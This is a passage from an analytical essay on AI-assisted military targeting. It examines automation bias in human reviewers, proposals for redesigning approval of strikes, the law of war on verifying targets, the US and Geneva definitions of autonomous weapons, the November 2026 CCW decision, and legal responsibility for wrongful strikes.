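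Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western armed forces can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it rather than abandon it. There are several ways to redesign it, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

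More time probably helps a reviewer only if they have something to check. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched answers more often in harder rounds, but those rounds could differ both in the time allowed and in how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

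Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite a study of meal planning in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants gave an answer before the robot spoke, so committing to a view first is not enough.

Showing a reviewer the reasons for a recommendation helps if the reviewer can test them. According to the Post, changing address often could raise a person's Lavender score. An analyst who saw that this was the main reason could ask whether the person was hiding or had fled the bombing. An analyst who saw only the score wouldn't know to ask. Senior Israeli commanders weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources.

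Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs got users to verify the machine's output independently.

If a second reviewer is added and each reviewer independently catches half of the mistakes, an average of 2.5 of the 10 wrong targets in the example get through. If the second reviewer just accepts the first one's verdict, the average is 5. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so a second reviewer who can see the first verdict may well defer to it. It would be better to hide that verdict and give the second reviewer different information.

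A machine could also do the second check. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its procedures after Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software could catch an outdated entry if it compares the entry with recent images. If both systems rely on the same old data, they will probably make the same mistake.

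Approval records don't show how often a reviewer catches errors, but an army could test this by secretly adding false targets to the list and counting how many the reviewer rejects. If it added 20, a reviewer who catches half of false targets would reject six or more of them about 98 percent of the time, while one who catches a tenth would do so only about 1 percent of the time.

There seems to be no published trial of using false targets to test the people who approve shots in military targeting. Airport screeners already face a similar test, in which software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. The false targets would have to resemble real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to spot the tests and miss the real mistakes. The system would also need a very reliable way to stop an approved false target from reaching a weapon.

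An army could limit how many targets each person approves. At 20 seconds each, one person can approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. A limit of 16 would leave half an hour for each. RUSI attributes the haste in Gaza to fatigue and pressure to produce numbers, and a limit would reduce both. But it wouldn't ensure that people used the half hour well, and an army that bought AI to attack more targets is unlikely to accept it.

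These remedies suit planned attacks much better than firefights. A soldier whose rifle sight ranks approaching drones can't wait for a colleague's opinion. Most of the checking for such weapons has to happen earlier, when the army tests the software and trains soldiers to recognise its mistakes.

### Unaided soldiers also make mistakes

People make deadly mistakes without AI. In September 2016, before the US military introduced its Maven targeting system, an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 friendly troops. People also sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

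Deferring to a machine can save lives if the machine is accurate enough. Holbrook's participants were wrong 28 to 35 percent of the time before they received the robot's advice. With a robot that was right 90 percent of the time, they would have made fewer mistakes by copying it than by trusting themselves.

More accurate machines may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. But fewer mistakes can still get through with the more accurate machine. If 2 of 100 suggestions are wrong and a careless reviewer catches a tenth of the mistakes, an average of 1.8 get through, compared with 5 for the careful reviewer in the original example.

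The comparison changes if the machine also leads an army to attack more often. A former Israeli chief of staff said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the AI system produced 100 a day. Suppose the analysts were wrong 30 percent of the time and the machine 10 percent. The analysts would produce 15 wrong targets in a year, and the machine would produce 20 in two days.

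There is little evidence from real wars on whether AI has reduced mistakes overall. The IDF told the Post that its tools had minimised collateral damage. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. But it puts the burden on armed forces to show that their systems save civilians.

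Even if a machine never misidentified anyone, someone would still have to decide whether to strike. Summers describes British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike on the right person can still turn a community against the force that carried it out. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is a man has no time to consider that risk.

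## What the law requires and where it draws the line

The law of war has no rule about how soon a weapon must fire after a person gives permission. Its rules apply to the people who attack, and several continue to apply until the weapon strikes. Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it. But Sari notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. Most lawyers think the other rules on attack discussed below are customary law too.

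### Duties that last until the strike

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only fighters, military objectives and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. A soldier who locks a SMASH sight onto a gunman has complied so far. If the soldier then sees the lock jump to someone walking past, they have to let go of the trigger, because continuing would be an attack on a civilian.

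Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, which include the danger to the attacker's own troops. Britain's military manual applies this duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative, as long as they have some discretion over the attack. The user of a semi-automated rifle therefore has the duty too.

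Identifying a target once may not be enough. Norway's manual tells forces that lose sight of a person they are attacking to identify that person again. An Arbel user who keeps firing at a doorway after the man in it has ducked inside hasn't identified the next person to appear there.

Armies disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway requires that it be more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Under the US manual, being a man of military age is not enough by itself to make someone a target. By that standard, a reviewer in Gaza who confirmed only that a target was male added almost nothing to the verification. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that before attacking a civilian suspected of joining the fighting, the army needs "information which has been most thoroughly verified".

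Attacking a lawful target may still be unlawful because of who is nearby. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. If a family walks up to a targeted truck, a strike on it doesn't automatically become unlawful, but someone has to weigh the danger to the family, and an operator who approved the strike when the road was empty hasn't done so.

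Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The user of a TrackingPoint or SMASH rifle can follow this rule because they are watching the target and can stop. But the duty depends on someone noticing the problem, so an army that watches its targets less will be required to cancel fewer attacks.

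Another part of Article 57 limits this advantage by requiring attackers to take all feasible precautions, when choosing their weapons, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A commander who could have used a drone with a working link needs a good reason, such as heavy jamming, to send one without a link.

Article 41 protects people who surrender, who are already in enemy hands, or who can't defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They lose this protection if they do something hostile or try to escape. Attackers may not target anyone they recognise as protected, or should recognise as protected in the circumstances.

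If someone surrenders 0.2 seconds before the shot, no soldier could recognise it in time, so firing is not a violation. An attentive soldier could recognise a surrender within 1.6 seconds and would have to stop. It is less clear how the rule applies to a drone that strikes ten minutes after anyone last looked. The operator didn't and couldn't recognise the surrender, but the relevant circumstances arguably include the earlier decision to send a weapon that can't recognise surrender to a place where soldiers were likely to give up. Otherwise, an army could avoid the rule by buying weapons without cameras.

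### When the machine finds the target

Sari's main argument is about when people can finish verifying a target. He reads Article 57 as referring to particular people and objects rather than categories. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

At the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, international judges refused to accept that the kind of zone in which an attack happened made it lawful. By the same reasoning, crossing an unmarked line in Gaza would not be enough to make someone a lawful target.

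Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the intended one. If an operator has picked out a particular truck, people can do all of this before launch, though they have to keep the information current. If the drone has to find the truck itself, nobody can confirm at takeoff which truck it will hit. Sari concludes that people can't fully discharge the duty to verify targets when they activate such a weapon, so the duty continues after activation and the machine performs part of it.

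Sari illustrates this with two configurations based on Israeli weapons: the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, and the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can recognise targets with a camera. An operator normally assigns each SPICE-250 a target. Sari imagines giving such a weapon more freedom by sending it to search an area for mobile air defences and artillery whose positions are unknown.

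| Part of the duty | Modelled on the Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar signals; people supply the rest | The weapon searches by camera; people supply the rest |
| Judging reliability | The weapon compares each signal with a stored library | The weapon compares each object with features it has learned |
| Deciding what is a military objective | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the system changes its own target profiles |
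| Confirming the individual target | The weapon, from the radar signal itself | The weapon, which may also rank several objects and track one until impact |

Target identification is easier for the Harpy model because it detects the signal that defines a hostile radar. The camera-guided weapon has to rely on appearance, and it may have learned features that don't reliably identify a target, like the classifier that treated snow as evidence of a wolf. If the software can also adjust its target profiles after launch, it may start to change what people approved.

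The same timing problem affects proportionality, because nobody can weigh the danger to people around a target that the weapon hasn't found yet. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which takes time and needs a link. It could make the judgement itself, though he thinks current systems aren't good enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians, which would be safest for bystanders but would make the weapon much less useful. If it also avoided every civilian building, it could hardly attack anything in a town.

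The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must make the legal judgements and can't delegate them to a machine, although machines may do technical tasks. Once activated, an autonomous weapon acts without a person, so in the ICRC's view the user must assess every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It wants limits on targets, area and time because nobody could make such an assessment without them.

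Sari replies that this position would make every autonomous weapon that finds its own targets unlawful, because it requires a person to confirm the individual target and no person can do so before launch. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most states do. He thinks they should therefore drop the claim that machines may never make legal assessments. In his view, a machine that holds fire when a match is too uncertain is applying the rule about doubt just as a soldier should.

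A commander who knows that every active radar on an island belongs to the enemy has made sure that any radar the drone could attack there is a lawful target, even though she has not identified the individual radar. The ICRC can accept this as verification without making all autonomous weapons unlawful. But commanders seldom know this much about a place, or know it for long.

A machine's verification depends on the same kind of knowledge. Suppose the software recognises every army truck but wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in a thousand. Where army trucks are as common as civilian vehicles, nearly everything it accepts is military. On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles for every army truck, about half of the vehicles it accepts are civilian. The software is equally accurate in both places, but on the second road it doesn't meet even Norway's "more likely than not" standard. Somebody therefore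 has to know what traffic is on a road before sending the machine there.

Sari thinks the law generally requires people to check a target themselves if they can feasibly do so, and do it more reliably than the machine. He would let the machine do all the verification only if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. The two views mostly agree about a radar in the desert. They differ most when a person could check the target but doing so would let it escape.

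### The definitions in Washington and Geneva

Directive 3000.09 is US Department of Defense policy, not international law. It separates weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, steer itself to them and control the "timing of when to fire", as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

Pentagon policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, but most types need approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. Horowitz, who worked on revising the policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the dangers, but accepted that it showed the department was serious about having a policy.

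The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous drone that lost contact with its operator wouldn't pick a new target by itself. The drone could still attack the target its operator had already selected.

The policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public. CSIS favours treating the whole chain of systems that finds and strikes a target as a weapon, which could extend the policy to targeting software that does not itself fire. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, argued that building human control into weapons would protect people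 better than defining the weapons.

A group of government experts in Geneva has been drafting a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in these tasks.

The draft adds that a weapon still meets the definition if a person set the parameters of its targets. Without this clause, the definition would cover almost no weapons, because somebody always sets some parameters.

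But some states worried that the December wording also covered homing missiles, which armies already use lawfully. The June 2026 version therefore excludes any weapon whose users determine the specific target or group of targets. The definition still covers a weapon if its users only define a set of possible targets or their characteristics.

The phrase "group of targets" could still have become a loophole. When the experts met in September to finish their report, the chair put on record that a specific group is one the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that interpretation, if the attackers name only a class of targets and the weapon finds the members, the definition covers the weapon. Another United Nations transcript shows that Nigeria was among the states that supported adding the word "specific".

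This helps clarify the example of the drone swarm sent after a formation of tanks. While the tanks are together, the brigade has determined a specific group of targets. If they scatter and the drones start looking for tanks that might have belonged to the formation, the drones are in effect searching for a class of target. The weapon could then come under the definition partway through the mission, even if no one touched the controls.

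### Where each weapon falls

The table applies the definitions to weapons as their makers or users have described them. The last column combines the June draft with the chair's September interpretation.

| Weapon | US directive | December 2025 draft | June and September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrackingPoint rifle | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside |
| SMASH rifle | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside |
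| Remote gun used in Iran | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside |
| Drone locked onto one truck | Semi-autonomous | Probably outside | Outside |
| Drone searching an area for a type of target | Autonomous | Inside | Inside |
| Gun that needs approval only because of a setting | Depends on the mode | Probably inside | Unclear |

The Geneva drafts cover only weapons that can recognise objects, select a target and time the shot without a person. A SMASH sight recognises objects and times the shot, but the soldier selects the target, so the drafts don't cover it. Some states objected that this limit is too easy to avoid. An army could say that a weapon doesn't select its own targets as long as a person approves each one the machine proposes, even if that person spends only a few seconds on it and gives it little scrutiny.

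A gun with an approval setting is hard to classify because the texts treat capability differently. The US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do, so a gun set to wait for approval meets it. The chair in Geneva said that capability matters, not purpose, which would bring a gun that could fire alone after a change of setting within the Geneva definition. But the June text excludes a weapon when its users determine the specific target, as the operator of such a gun does with every approval. That exclusion would exclude very little if capability alone were decisive, so the gun probably falls outside the definition while a person picks each target and within it once the approval setting is off. States that sell such guns will prefer that reading.

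None of these definitions limits the time between permission and release, so automated release alone never makes a weapon autonomous under them. They exclude a drone that flies on for ten minutes after its operator locks it onto a truck, even though the operator knows less about the scene than a soldier supervising an autonomous gun.

Being outside has consequences. The December draft lists measures that states should take with autonomous weapons:

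- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- making sure the weapon can't significantly change its mission by itself, including through machine learning
- making sure people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

If states followed the last measure, it would rule out using autonomous weapons to target people. None of the four measures applies to the locked drone, although a time limit or a way to call it off would be just as useful there. States that have joined the Protocol must still review the legality of any new weapon under Article 36. Reviewers could check whether releasing the trigger cancels the shot, or what a drone does when its link fails, but the Geneva definition gives them no reason to do so.

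### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November and gave the group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding until the drafting is finished, according to the legal news site Jurist.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding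 rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward".

Russia is right that the existing rules apply. An army that sends a drone to attack whatever it finds in a city can't defend itself by pointing out that no treaty mentions drones. But Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether the same article allows a machine to verify a target, so existing law doesn't settle how much an army may delegate. A new instrument could settle that, even if it only clarified existing duties.

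The talks may not produce a treaty. In September, Turkey, home of the company that makes the Songar gun drone, said it could accept the experts' text only if it was understood to create no new obligations. Turkey also said the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Because the talks require consensus, any state with that view can block agreement in 2028 as well, unless supporters of a treaty negotiate one elsewhere without that rule, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions.

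### Killing outside armed conflict

In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment, such as one who is asleep. Outside armed conflict, the right to life makes that unlawful. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms allow intentional lethal shooting only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and officers must normally give a warning.

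The reason for the shot therefore has to exist when the gun fires. A police marksman may aim at a man holding a knife to a hostage's throat, but may no longer kill him if the man drops the knife. A rifle that delays the shot until it is aligned best may fire after the knife has dropped, and a sight that tracks the man's head has no information about the knife. A short delay matters more in policing than in war, because a soldier may still shoot a fighter who has dropped his weapon but has not surrendered.

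The law covers the planning of an operation as well as the shot itself. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA, an armed Irish republican group, because their superiors had told them, wrongly, that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed enough for the chance that their information was wrong. The same reasoning could apply to a police force that gave officers a sight without telling them when its software makes mistakes.

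The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh would be very hard to justify under this test. Whether Israel and Iran were in an armed conflict in November 2020 is open to argument. If they weren't, the accuracy of the gun and the presence of a human operator make no difference, because nothing in the published accounts suggests he was about to kill anyone as he drove to his country house. A Bullfrog guarding a border would raise the same problem if it fired at people for crossing a line.

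The West Bank gun towers are a more complicated case. Israel denies that its human rights treaties apply there, but the International Court of Justice concluded in 2004 that they do. Soldiers controlling a crowd are often doing police work, even in occupied territory. Sponge-tipped bullets and tear gas are easier to justify than live rounds, but soldiers must still use no more force than they need. Residents' complaint that the guns fire without warning is therefore a legal objection as well as a practical one.

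### Who answers for a wrong shot

The December draft from Geneva states that responsibility can't be transferred to machines. Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in *Box V* (2026), its March statement to the experts. The principle prevents an army from blaming its software, but it doesn't identify which person is responsible.

The state is usually the easiest party to hold legally responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do in a war, including their mistakes. This responsibility can lead to compensation, though a family in a war zone may have no court in which to claim it.

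Criminal responsibility is narrower because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have also accepted recklessness. A soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter has not usually committed a war crime, whether or not a computer helped with the shot. The same is true if a SMASH lock jumps to a bystander too late for the soldier to react. But a soldier who saw the lock jump and kept holding the trigger cannot use the computer's part in the shot as a defence.

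Commanders can be guilty of crimes by their subordinates if they knew or had reason to know about them and failed to act. This rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a drone can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander was personally at fault, for example by sending a drone to search a busy road while knowing how often it mistook buses for army trucks. A commander who never asked about the error rate might escape conviction, which would discourage commanders from asking. The December draft tries to reduce such ignorance by requiring testing, training and displays that people can understand.

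Manufacturers are difficult to sue over military weapons. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, protects a company from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about. A maker that hid a known fault in its tracking software would lose that protection. TrackingPoint sold to private hunters, so it could not have used this defence if a tampered sight had caused a customer to shoot another hunter. Whoever tampered with the sight would also have been liable, and the customer might have been too if he fired with a road behind the deer.

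The Minab school strike shows how responsibility can spread across many people. Verification requires reasonably current information, so approving a target based on old information without checking its date could breach Article 57, even if the reviewer believed the target was a military site. According to the reported findings, staff cuts and overreliance on AI also contributed, and the people who made those choices may never have seen the target. The state would be responsible for a breach, but a prosecutor might find nobody with the knowledge that a war crime requires.

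Autonomy sometimes makes less difference to a legal case than it seems. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could not establish whether the drone's software had recognised the propane tanks before it hit the apartment building. A court would want to know, but it could start with the people who sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. They would have to explain why the station was a military objective, what they knew about the drone's ability to fly around buildings, and why they thought the danger to residents was acceptable.
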